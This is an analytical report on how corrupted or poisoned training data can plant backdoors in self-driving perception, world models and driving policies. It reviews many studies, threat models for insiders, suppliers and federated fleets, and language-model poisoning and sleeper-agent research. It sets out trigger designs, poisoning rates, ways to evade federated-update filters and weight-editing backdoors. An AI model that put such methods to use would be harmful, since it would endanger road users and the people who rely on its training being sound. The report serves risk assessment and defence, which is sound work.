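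The calculation may still underestimate how hard random testing is, because it counts a subnetwork as detectable if the trigger works unusually often there compared with the rest. In one experiment, the trigger succeeded at most 8.5% of the time in any sampled subnetwork, yet 66 counted as detectable. A defender who didn't know the trigger would probably notice nothing wrong with those 66.

A car is likely to use only a small selection of the possible subnetworks, and a backdoor in one it never uses is harmless. If the developer has a test that works on a single network, testing each configuration the car can select within its operational design domain could therefore take less work and be more informative than sampling subnetworks at random.

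Oygenblik reports in *VillainNet presented at CCS 25* that the conference's evaluation committee gave the study's software its "Results Reproducible" badge, so the measurements are probably sound. They cover only image classification, with triggers added digitally. In the storm example, the car might misread a stop sign in heavy rain but read the same sign correctly on every dry day. Test drives in good weather would then not reveal the problem, even with the trigger on the sign.

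### Other sensors and later frames

A real car usually relies on more than a single output from one camera. Lidar can detect a solid object where the segmentation model reports empty road, a map can show that a detected lane is in the wrong place, and tracking software can keep a record of a pedestrian detected in earlier frames. These checks probably correct many wrong outputs, so an attack success rate measured on images is not a crash rate.

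Experiments on combined sensors partly support this objection. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that fuse camera and lidar data to locate objects in three dimensions. These detectors project the lidar points onto the camera image and use only the image information at those points. Because the points are sparse, the detectors ignore most of a sticker's pixels, and the ones they use vary from one image to the next. This made backdoors designed for cameras alone much weaker.

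The protection did not hold against triggers designed with fusion in mind. Chaturvedi and colleagues used these triggers and were far more successful at making the system miss vehicles or draw smaller boxes around them. They changed the camera images and labels but not the lidar data.

A sticker visible only to the camera can override a correct lidar reading because the fused network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor. In the planted examples, the lidar shows a vehicle, the camera shows the vehicle with a sticker, and the label records no vehicle. The network can fit these examples by learning to disregard the lidar whenever the sticker is present, so fusing the sensors inside a single trained network does not provide an independent check.

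Separate detectors that vote, as in BMW's framework, should do better if only the camera detector has learned the backdoor. Lidar detectors can have backdoors too, but the triggers in earlier experiments were bulky. Chaturvedi and colleagues mention a cargo bag more than a metre long on a car's roof.

Tracking helps more when the detector's errors are scattered than when they persist across frames. Suppose that a backdoored detector misses a pedestrian in 75% of frames and that the tracker drops anyone who goes undetected for five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five frames of a given sequence is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. But a trigger usually stays in view from one frame to the next, so the misses are likely to come in runs, and the chance could be close to 75%. If the trigger is visible from the start, the tracker may never start tracking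 the pedestrian.

The lane, segmentation and VillainNet experiments scored images one at a time, so they do not show how often a car would recover from a misreading. Better perception checks would do little against a backdoor in a world model or driving policy, which can cause a dangerous action even when the car has detected everything correctly.

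## How does corrupted training reach prediction and driving decisions?

A car can detect everyone on the road and still drive at one of them, because prediction and planning also depend on what the models learned. Suppose a car's detector finds the woman who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet at the kerb, facing away from the road. If nearly everyone in the recorded drives moved in the direction they faced, the prediction model will probably forecast that she will move away from the road. Nothing in that forecast would make the planner slow the car as she backs into the lane.

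That case is hypothetical, but Shuai and colleagues produced a similar failure on purpose in *BadDreamer*, where an oncoming delivery rider vanishes from a world model's forecast.

### The rider who vanishes

Shuai and colleagues used two linked research models. VaViM, the world model, takes four frames from a front camera and predicts the next four. VaVAM, the planner, uses VaViM's internal representation of that future to output waypoints, the positions the car should reach next.

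The researchers fine-tuned VaViM on short clips from nuScenes. In 5% of the clips, they added a delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. VaViM learned to predict that such a rider soon disappears. They then froze VaViM and trained the planner on clean drives with correct trajectories.

They tested cases in which the rider was visible in all four input frames and the right response was to slow down or stop:

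| Clips corrupted | Rider missing from predicted video | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

When the test also included cases with the rider in only some of the input frames, both failures occurred 64.8% of the time at 5% corruption.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal the corruption. The corrupted model's predicted video was slightly closer to real video than the clean model's, and its planned paths on normal drives were slightly more accurate. The accuracy score uses only the best of ten sampled paths, which makes it lenient even for a model without a backdoor.

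Shuai and colleagues don't state how many triggered cases they tested. An appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% model, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%. Every figure in the table except 90.3% fits a total of 80 cases. If there were 80, the true rate for both failures could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 92%, far above the clean model's 12.5%.

The backdoor also affected riders it was not meant for. Both failures occurred in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as evidence that the model responds mainly to the yellow rider, but they are still two to two and a half times the clean model's rate for the yellow rider. The study gives no clean-model rate for the blue rider or the bicycle, so some of the excess may come from the way both models handle edited images. If the backdoor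 caused the rest, the planted clips endangered ordinary cyclists too, and a test with enough ordinary cyclists might have exposed the fault.

According to Shuai and colleagues, the planner drives on because the forecast shows a clear road. The 5% results fit this account, since the planner drove on in 93% of cases where the rider had vanished from the predicted video and in about 55% of cases where the rider was still visible. In the 2.5% results, however, it drove on in 81% of cases with a vanished rider and in every case with a visible one, which the account does not explain. Only 11 of the 80 cases would have had a visible rider, so this may be chance. Another possible explanation is that the corruption reaches the planner through the internal representation even when the predicted video looks right.

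The experiment covers one system with one camera and one kind of trigger, and it is open-loop, so no car carried out the planned paths. The measure of danger is also crude. A case counts as driving on if the planned path ends at least 1.0 units ahead, presumably metres, which doesn't distinguish a car that brakes late from one that never brakes. Even the clean system drives on in one case out of six, so it is a research model that no company would put on the road.

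### How small errors grow

*BadDreamer* scored each forecast separately. But on a road, every decision changes what the camera records next, so in behaviour cloning a small error can grow into a large one.

Let ε be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert driver, measured in situations from the expert's own drives. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total expected cost J of the learned policy π can exceed that of the expert's policy π* by an amount that grows with the square of T:

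J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the extra cost would be only about εT. The additional factor of T comes from drives in which it does not recover. A mistake at any of the T steps can take the car into a situation that is not in the recordings. The error rate ε does not measure performance in such situations, so the policy may get every remaining decision wrong, and there can be almost T of them.

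At ten decisions a second, T is 600 for one minute of driving. Suppose ε is 0.001, which looks like a very good test result. A car that recovered immediately from each mistake would make 0.6 wrong decisions a minute, but the bound allows 0.001 × 600² = 360, or 36 seconds of bad driving. The bound is loose even for a car that never recovers. If such a car errs with probability 0.001 at each step until its first mistake and is wrong from then on, it makes about 149 wrong decisions a minute on average, or about 15 seconds of bad driving. To guarantee fewer than one extra wrong decision a minute from this bound alone, a developer would need ε below 1 in 360,000.

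Corrupted demonstrations can raise ε. Under the bound, an increase from 0.001 to 0.0011 adds 0.06 wrong decisions a minute if the car always recovers and up to 36 if it doesn't.

The bound does not account for bad demonstrations or some backdoors. It compares the car with the driver it copied, so if that driver rolled through stop signs, a car that does the same has made no error. And because ε is an average over the expert's drives, a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those drives adds nothing to ε, even if the car fails every time it meets the trigger.

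### When the bound is too pessimistic

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a better bound for cars that can recover from mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεT. If the expert needs one second to recover, u is about 10, and the bound in the example falls from 360 wrong decisions a minute to 6.

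This bound requires ε to hold in the situations that the learned policy gets itself into, a condition that ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't meet. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger, in which the learned policy drives, an expert records the right action at each step, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains. This gives the policy practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but the new labels can also be wrong.

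How much the better bound helps depends on how easily the car can recover from the mistake. A car that drifts 10 centimetres off the centre of its lane can easily steer back, so u is small. If the car brakes half a second late for a child, even an expert may be unable to prevent the collision, so u is large.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with logarithmic loss, the performance gap between the policy and the expert can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T², even without an expert to correct the car. The result also requires a single policy for every step, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that can represent that expert exactly. Because the loss adds up over the whole drive, it limits the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point, and a departure can add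 at most T to the gap. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the policy worse once the researchers had put the rewards on a common scale.

Human drivers are less consistent than this expert. Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² cannot be avoided in general when the expert's choices vary, though a car that can recover from its mistakes may still avoid it. Corrupted drives make the assumptions harder to meet because the data no longer come from one consistent driver.

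For steering, the bound may not be pessimistic. Steering angles are continuous, and a model almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so counting mismatches as errors no longer works. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Even so, when any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the recordings is in control, its error exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This holds for offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning. For example, if a car is one centimetre off its path and the gap widens by 10% with each decision, the car is 1.2 metres off after five seconds.

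This happens because recordings don't show how a vehicle responds to actions the expert never took. Two vehicles can look identical in the data, yet the correction that steadies one can destabilise the other. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Their experiments suggest that it also helps to use action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both remedies, and notes that a policy fitted to an expert's actions is only guaranteed to match the expert close to the expert's own path. Many planners already output a path several seconds long, which resembles an action chunk, but a car that replans ten times a second may lose much of the benefit.

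These worst cases are mathematical constructions, and a real car with a well-tuned controller probably does much better. The lesson about variety seems the most useful for corrupted data. If faulty sensors or careless filtering remove recordings of drivers correcting a drift, the remaining data can look cleaner but produce a less stable policy.

### A manoeuvre as the trigger

A driving policy can also learn a dangerous rule when all the traffic information it receives is correct. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used manoeuvres by other cars as triggers. In the simplest trigger, two cars pass the learner's car at the same time. In the others, one car passes or brakes while a second overtakes. In the poisoned drives, the researchers paired the manoeuvre with a sudden left turn or stop and altered the recorded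 rewards.

The policies ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, so each action affected what happened next. They received data on the car's heading, its speed and the surrounding traffic directly from the simulator, without camera images. In the main experiments, the poisoning rate was 10%. The table gives the share of drives that failed to reach their destination when the planted action was a left turn. Each figure comes from 100 drives, and the ranges cover the three manoeuvres.

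| Map | Clean policy | Poisoned policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

Poisoning worsened driving even without the trigger, but a developer who looked only at average reward would have missed this. On the hard map with no trigger present, the policy poisoned with the simplest manoeuvre failed in 33% of drives, compared with 18% for the clean policy, although their average rewards were almost equal, at 268 and 267.

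Chen and colleagues also tried poisoning rates of 20%, 30% and 40% on the hard map. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but lowered the ordinary reward, which made the corruption easier to notice. With the best-performing algorithm, the simplest manoeuvre caused a failure every time even at a 10% rate.

The study reports that the attack worked on all three algorithms it compared, but its results for behaviour cloning are weaker. On the hard map, the trigger pulled the cloned policy well off a clean policy's path and lowered its average reward from 219 to 193. But the car did not fail more often with the trigger: it failed on 31% of drives with it and 35% without it. The researchers had corrupted both rewards and actions, and behaviour cloning ignores rewards, which may partly explain the weaker results. The cloned policy also drove poorly even without the trigger.

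To keep the backdoor narrow, Chen and colleagues added as many harmless drives as poisoned ones, with similar manoeuvres and correct responses. This reduced the policy's failure rate from 78–100% to at most 13% in drives where other cars did something merely similar to the trigger. Accidental corruption usually comes without such counterexamples, so a policy that learns a false rule by accident will tend to apply it to similar situations too, which gives testers a better chance of finding it.

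A drive in these tests can fail without a crash if the car stops suddenly and never reaches its destination. Such a stop would still be dangerous on a motorway.

### Poisoned data with correct labels

Chen and colleagues changed the recorded actions, which a careful reviewer might notice, but Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) left the expert's actions unchanged in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*. Their policy learned to drive in a simple racing game from small images, choosing among five actions. The researchers put a red patch of 3 × 3 pixels on 5% of the images in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of all images. The trained policy accelerated about 96% of the time when it received the patch. Without the patch, its average score was 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data.

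Anyone rechecking these labels would find no errors, because the expert did accelerate in each image. The false rule comes from the patch appearing only with acceleration.

The same study contains the most direct evidence here on how errors grow. Kalra and colleagues limited the trigger to 100 frames in each drive. When they chose the frames at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they chose frames where the policy gave a very high probability to an action other than accelerating, such as in a sharp bend, the score fell to −4,732. With a less conspicuous patch, the score fell much less, from 858 to 577.

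The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of timing. The expert accelerated in about 46% of the images, so nearly half of the randomly chosen triggers probably prompted an action the policy would have taken anyway. This would explain only a factor of about two, but the loss with the red patch was more than 100 times as large. Most of the difference must come from where the mistakes happened, because the car can recover on a straight road but in a bend it leaves the track and reaches places the expert never drove.

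Accidental errors confined to the recordings of sharp bends would therefore probably do far more harm than the same number spread over straight roads.

### Vision-language driving models

Studies of vision-language models mostly test the model's answers rather than how a car drives. An early one, *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used everyday objects such as a red balloon to cause unsafe responses, including sudden acceleration.

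Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to make models answer slowly rather than wrongly. They overlaid faint reflections, for example of a bicycle, on some training images and put a long, irrelevant text before the correct answer. With 10% of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate on the two models ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the reflected object and the text. The success rate also depended strongly on the share of poisoned images. For the larger model and the bicycle reflection, it rose from 2.87% with 5% of images poisoned to 70.92% with 20%.

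In one example, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If the on-board computer produces about 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, the extra text adds about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. The normal answer already takes almost five seconds at that rate, so no sensible design would wait for it before braking. The delay could still matter for slower decisions, such as how to pass a road closure. Ordinary test drives might well trigger the backdoor, because reflections are common in traffic and the backdoor partly carried over from one reflected object to another.

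The graffiti study by Wang and colleagues reports higher success rates, from 75% to 100% at poisoning rates of 2.5% to 10%. The trigger, however, had two parts: graffiti on a wall and a question to the model in Chinese instead of English. The researchers also tested each part alone, and the averages over the three poisoning rates show which one did the work:

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
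|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30% | 12% |
| Chinese question only | 85% | 95% |
| Both | 87% | 90% |

The larger model responded more often to the question alone than to the combination. A car could encounter graffiti on any street, but the question has to come from a passenger or the car's own software. The study is therefore weak evidence that graffiti could make a car misbehave. Its success rates are also all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that each was measured on only about 20 test cases.

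Both studies used models that answer questions about driving scenes, and neither used the answers to control a car. Outside driving, *BadVLA* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports success rates near 100% for backdoors in vision-language-action models, which output a robot's movements directly. This suggests that the vulnerability does not depend on the question-answering format, but results from a robot benchmark may not apply to driving in traffic.

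### Where an engineer can still see the error

In a modular system, the prediction component forecasts where each road user will go, and a few seconds later the car's log records where they went. Engineers can therefore find wrong forecasts without paying for labels. But they have to check groups of road users separately, because an overall average would hide errors confined to one group, such as delivery riders in yellow.

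What remains visible depends on which part of the system learned the fault:

| Part that learned the fault | What is false | Where an engineer can look |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The lane is empty | The list of detected objects |
| Separate prediction component | The rider will leave the lane | The forecast, compared with what happened next |
| World model feeding a planner | The rider will vanish | The predicted video, if the developer decodes it |
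| Driving policy | Nothing about the scene | The chosen action |

World models fall in the middle. VaViM's predicted frames show an empty road where the rider should be, and anyone watching them would notice. But the planner does not need the video, so a developer may not generate it in the car. The 2.5% results also suggest that a planner can keep driving while the video still shows the rider. A correct-looking video is therefore less reassuring than a correct list of objects that the planner uses.

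The manoeuvre backdoor leaves the least evidence. The policy's inputs correctly describe two cars passing, and only its response is wrong. A wrong recorded action can cause the same kind of fault in an end-to-end network, because training can leave the object-detecting layers accurate and build the faulty response into later layers. In that case, an engineer who inspected the intermediate outputs would see nothing wrong.

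The explanations a vision-language model generates for its driving decisions can't be relied on to reveal corrupted training, because they are learned outputs too. If training examples pair a bad action with a reasonable explanation, the model can learn to produce both.

Modular designs make such faults easier to locate but don't stop them from spreading. *BadDreamer* had a clear boundary between the world model and the planner, and the researchers trained the planner on clean data. The planner still drove on because it had learned to rely on forecasts that were normally right.

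### How much of the evidence is closed-loop

Of the five studies described in most detail here, two tested the policy in a closed loop:

| Study | Corrupted model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | World model | Open-loop, on edited recordings |
| Chen and colleagues | Offline reinforcement learning policy | Closed-loop, in a simulator without camera images |
| Kalra and colleagues | Behaviour-cloning policy | Closed-loop, in a simple racing game |
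| Liu and colleagues | Vision-language models | Answers to questions about images |
| Wang and colleagues | Vision-language models | Answers to questions about images |

None of the five studies used a real car, and neither of the closed-loop tests included realistic camera images. The studies show that corrupted training can produce dangerous decisions in simple driving tasks, but they don't show how often a full driving system would crash.

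Researchers could better test models with corrupted training by running them in a closed loop in a simulator. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues tested end-to-end driving models this way in CARLA, which has realistic street scenes, but they studied interference with the camera during driving, such as blur caused by sound waves. For robots more generally, *AttackVLA* (2025) notes that most attacks on vision-language-action models lack real-world validation, and adds tests on physical hardware.

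A closed-loop test could make the *BadDreamer* result look better or worse. The car would get new frames with every decision, and another chance to forecast correctly. But the rider would still be in those frames, so the world model might repeat its mistake each time. As the rider came closer and filled more of the image than in the planted clips, the false rule might stop working, perhaps early enough for the car to brake. If the car and rider approach each other at a combined 60 km/h, each second of delay brings them about 17 metres closer.

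## How likely is deliberate corruption of a real fleet's training data?

The researchers who planted backdoors in driving models could edit the training data freely. Someone attacking a real fleet would have to get false examples into the company's data, past its filters and into a model that the company deploys. How hard this is depends on the attacker's access and on how many examples the attack needs.

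### Who could reach the data

Self-driving companies often outsource labelling. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) notes that language model developers also buy training data from outside contractors. Attackers could infiltrate these contractors, though how practical this would be is less well studied.

An annotator can change labels but not images, so the trigger would have to be something the cars already record, such as a particular kind of van. If a firm distributes images at random among 200 annotators, one dishonest annotator labels about 0.5% of the vans. The other 99.5% keep their correct labels, and the model learns from those. But someone who controls the firm's scripts or written guidelines could change the label on every van, so a hacked or dishonest labelling firm is a much larger threat than a single annotator.

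An insider at the driving company may be able to change images, labels and rewards, but one who can change the finished model's stored weights would probably find it faster to plant a backdoor there. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can do this. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), but the attacker must be able to change the stored weights. Microsoft demonstrated it on AI agents, not cars.

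The publisher of a dataset or pretrained model controls its contents but not who uses it. Universities and start-ups depend on public driving data far more than the leading fleets do. Developers often enlarge a dataset by generating new examples from old ones. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) considers how this could multiply planted lidar data, since examples generated from poisoned data may be poisoned too.

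People who stage scenes in front of data-collecting cars need no access to the company. They control what the cameras record, but not whether the company selects the recording for training, and annotators would still label the scene correctly. Correct labels did not prevent a backdoor in the racing-game study, but the researchers added the patch to hand-picked images after recording, which people staging scenes cannot do. World models seem more exposed because they learn from what happens next in a recording, which the person staging the scene controls. *Malice in Agentland* examines a similar route for AI agents, where an attacker poisons the environment in which training data is collected, but editing a web page is much easier than staging traffic.

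### Training shared among vehicles

In federated training, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting change in the weights, Δᵢ, to a central server. With N cars, the simplest way to combine the changes is to average them:

θ′ = θ + (1/N) Σ Δᵢ.

Here θ is the old weights and θ′ is the new ones. The company never sees the recordings, so it cannot check them for errors. An attacker who hacks a car doesn't need to corrupt its data, because they can make the car send any update Δᵢ they choose. One very large update could outweigh all the others in a plain average, so servers commonly shrink or reject updates that look unusual.

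*Poster* (2026), a short paper on a defence called FedWM-Guard, describes how attackers might get around such filters when a fleet trains a world model together. It assumes that the attackers control some cars with valid credentials and know how the server combines updates. They look for updates that pass the filter and barely change the model's short-term predictions but distort its longer forecasts, which the planner uses. A test of the next prediction step would then look normal. Delays also help the attackers, because late updates from uncompromised cars differ more from the current model, so the filter has to tolerate larger differences.

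Filters of this kind also rely on most of the cars not being hacked. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which uses federated training for a model that detects cyberattacks rather than one that drives, acknowledges that its filter guarantees nothing once the hacked share of the fleet passes a threshold. Even in a fleet of thousands, an attacker who can take over one car may be able to take over most of them, because cars with identical software have identical security holes. A company that uploads its recordings and trains centrally avoids this particular problem.

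### The sceptical case

The companies that run the leading fleets record and keep their own data, so an outsider would have to corrupt it through an employee or a supplier, or by changing what the cars record on the street. Outsiders also can't see how a company selects its data, which model it is training or when it will release a new version, so they would find it hard to tell whether an attack had worked.

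Many experiments also assume that the attacker controls an implausible amount of data. Most of the driving studies described earlier corrupted between 1% and 20% of the training examples, while Chen and colleagues and the lidar study corrupted up to 40%. In a fleet training set of 10 million clips, 5% is 500,000 clips. The recorded speed for relabelling KITTI was about 100 objects an hour. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to change one label in each clip. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that access to training data and models is often restricted. It concluded that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an impractically large share of the data. The survey was about AI in general, not vehicles.

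Attackers also have easier ways to fool a car. Data poisoning is only one of eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision systems that Gupta and Passerone list. In one experiment they describe, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier classify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Someone who wants one car to misread one sign has little reason to spend months poisoning a dataset, but a backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect a whole fleet.

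These are good reasons to think an outsider would struggle. The argument from poisoning rates is weaker, because it assumes an attacker needs a fixed share of the data.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption on language models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever an English question ended with a trigger phrase. They mixed different numbers of poisoned examples into training sets of three sizes. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples:

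| Size of training set | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50–90 | 5–9% |
| 10,000 | 50–90 | 0.5–0.9% |
| 100,000 | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% |

The share of training data that had to be corrupted fell a hundredfold, while the number of corrupted examples needed stayed about the same. The result for the largest training set is the least certain because cost limited the researchers to one or two runs at each setting.

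They also trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

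To describe the German-answer results, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula for the success rate S with k poisoned examples in a training set of n:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Solving it for k gives

k = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9).

The number of poisoned examples needed, k, grows extremely slowly with the number of training examples, n, because it depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For 80% success, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises k by 17%, and increasing it from 100,000 to 10 million raises k by another 9%. The formula is less reliable for k itself, giving 32 to 37 where the experiments needed 50 to 90, possibly because the published constant of 0.9 is rounded. The percentage increases don't depend on that constant. However, Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, and 10 million is 100 times larger than any n they tested.

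If the trend continued and applied to driving, about 100 poisoned clips would be enough in a set of 10 million, a rate of 0.001%. One person could change their labels in an hour.

### Whether this applies to driving models

Something similar is likely true of driving models, because clean examples without the trigger do not contradict a backdoor. Adding millions more of them, whether sentences or street scenes, does little to weaken it.

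But this reasoning fails if the trigger also occurs in ordinary traffic. Suppose that an attacker plants m images with the trigger and a false label, and that the trigger appears naturally in a share t of the n clean images, with correct labels. The share of trigger images with the false label is then

m / (m + tn).

Suppose an attacker plants 90 images (m = 90) and one in 1,000 clean images contains the trigger (t = 0.001), which might be realistic for a traffic cone of a certain type. With 1,000 clean images, 99% of the images containing the trigger have the false label. With 100,000 the share is 47%, and with 10 million it is 0.9%, so an ideal model would ignore the planted labels. For such a trigger, the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, as the sceptics assume. The triggers for the language models were strings that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so t was practically zero.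 A large fleet's data should therefore protect it fairly well against backdoors triggered by mud, cones or yellow jackets, but not against those triggered by a sticker designed as a trigger.

The driving experiments do not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because they typically varied the poisoning rate on a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. Repeating the lane study's 1% experiment with the same 177 poisoned images but all of CULane, about five times as much data, would separate the two by lowering the rate to 0.2% without changing the number of poisoned images.

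Experiments on models that combine images and text provide some indirect evidence. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had worked poorly at a 1% poisoning rate and found that all of them worked reliably at about 5%. Image triggers may therefore need more examples than text triggers. In *Phantasia* (2026), increasing the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 hardly changed the success rate, from 73.07% to 73.27% for answering questions about images and from 20.42% to 20.51% for captions. Adding poisoned examples evidently doesn't help beyond some point, but the experiment did not vary the amount of clean data.

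The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the company trains. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it from the highest setting they tried to the lowest, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Later training on clean data can also remove a backdoor. In another of their models, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. A driving company that keeps updating an old model with clean new recordings may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. If the company instead retrains from scratch on everything it has collected, the poisoned examples are spread throughout training, which made the attack most effective in the experiments.

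The language-model results apply most directly to driving systems that contain a language model. These include research models such as DriveLM and also Waymo's foundation model, whose vision-language part was trained using Google's Gemini. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, so no outside supplier is involved, but language models learn from public web text, which outsiders can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to corrupt their largest model.

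Such a backdoor would still have to survive all the later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) shows that one can. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and normal training on clean data followed, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. The success rate was still above zero when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. But these models operate a computer through typed commands. In a car, a backdoor learned from text would also have to respond to something in the camera image and change the planned path, which none of these experiments tested.

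### Attacks on AI supply chains

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. The report is evidence about the supply chain for AI models, not about cars, though driving companies may share that supply chain when they download datasets or weights.

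A real attack took place five days after Microsoft published that report. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit has more than 190,000 downloads a month. The hidden code copied login credentials, including those for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The attacker uploaded the second version after the package index had quarantined the first. Three security companies caught both versions.

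The code stole credentials but did not alter any training data. An attacker might use stolen credentials to replace a dataset or model that other developers download, so criminals already seek the kind of access that poisoning would need. However, they have easier ways to profit from that access than corrupting a car's training data.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam said the framing "gets ahead of the evidence" but agreed that the research warrants preparation.

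### What is known about the likelihood

None of these studies documents an attack on the training data of a production driving system. This is weak reassurance, because a backdoor causes no incidents until its trigger appears, and a resulting crash might look like an ordinary perception error. How often anyone attempts such an attack is unknown, as is the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a full-sized driving model. Insiders and suppliers seem the most plausible attackers, because they can reach the data without breaking in.

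A rough calculation shows how unlikely a backdoor would have to be for a company to ignore the risk. A fleet of Waymo's size drives about 200 million miles a year, or 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph. BMW's illustrative example sets a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour, which is 0.75 a year for this fleet. If a backdoor would cause ten such injuries before the company found it and withdrew the cars, a 7.5% chance of a backdoor doing so in a given year would equal the whole limit, and a chance of about 1 in 130 would equal a tenth of it. The existing evidence isn't enough to tell whether the real probability is above or below 1 in 130.

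## What would a robust training method have to guarantee, and what has been proved?

A company that cannot tell whether its training data are clean could still limit the damage by choosing a training method that tolerates some corruption. Let D be the clean data, r the corruption budget and A the training method. Let h(A(D′)) be the rate at which a car trained on D′ behaves hazardously in its operational design domain, and let τ be the safety target. The ideal guarantee is that for every dataset D′ within r changes of D,

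Pr[h(A(D′)) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − γ,

where γ is a small permitted chance of being wrong, such as 0.001. A car that never leaves the depot would satisfy this condition, so the method must also produce a car that can drive.

Nobody has proved such a guarantee for a complete driving system. Researchers have proved certificates that bound how much corruption can affect something narrower, such as a single decision or the average score in a game.

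### What the guarantee has to specify

"Every dataset within r changes" includes the worst one, built by an attacker who knows exactly how the company trains. But many certificates assume the dataset is complete before training starts. A fleet keeps collecting data, so an attacker could watch how one release behaves and adjust the next batch of corrupted drives. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies certificates for attackers who adapt this way.

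The guarantee also has to state the unit of r. A budget of ten covers ten boxes if the unit is a label, but 360,000 frames if the unit is a one-hour drive recorded at ten frames a second.

A guarantee must also define which hazards it covers. One that covers only missed pedestrians would still allow a car to brake hard for no reason, and one that covers only collisions would still allow it to drive past stopped school buses as long as it hit no one.

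A guarantee that rules out backdoors must hold in every situation someone could set up within the operational design domain, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average hazard rate in ordinary traffic.

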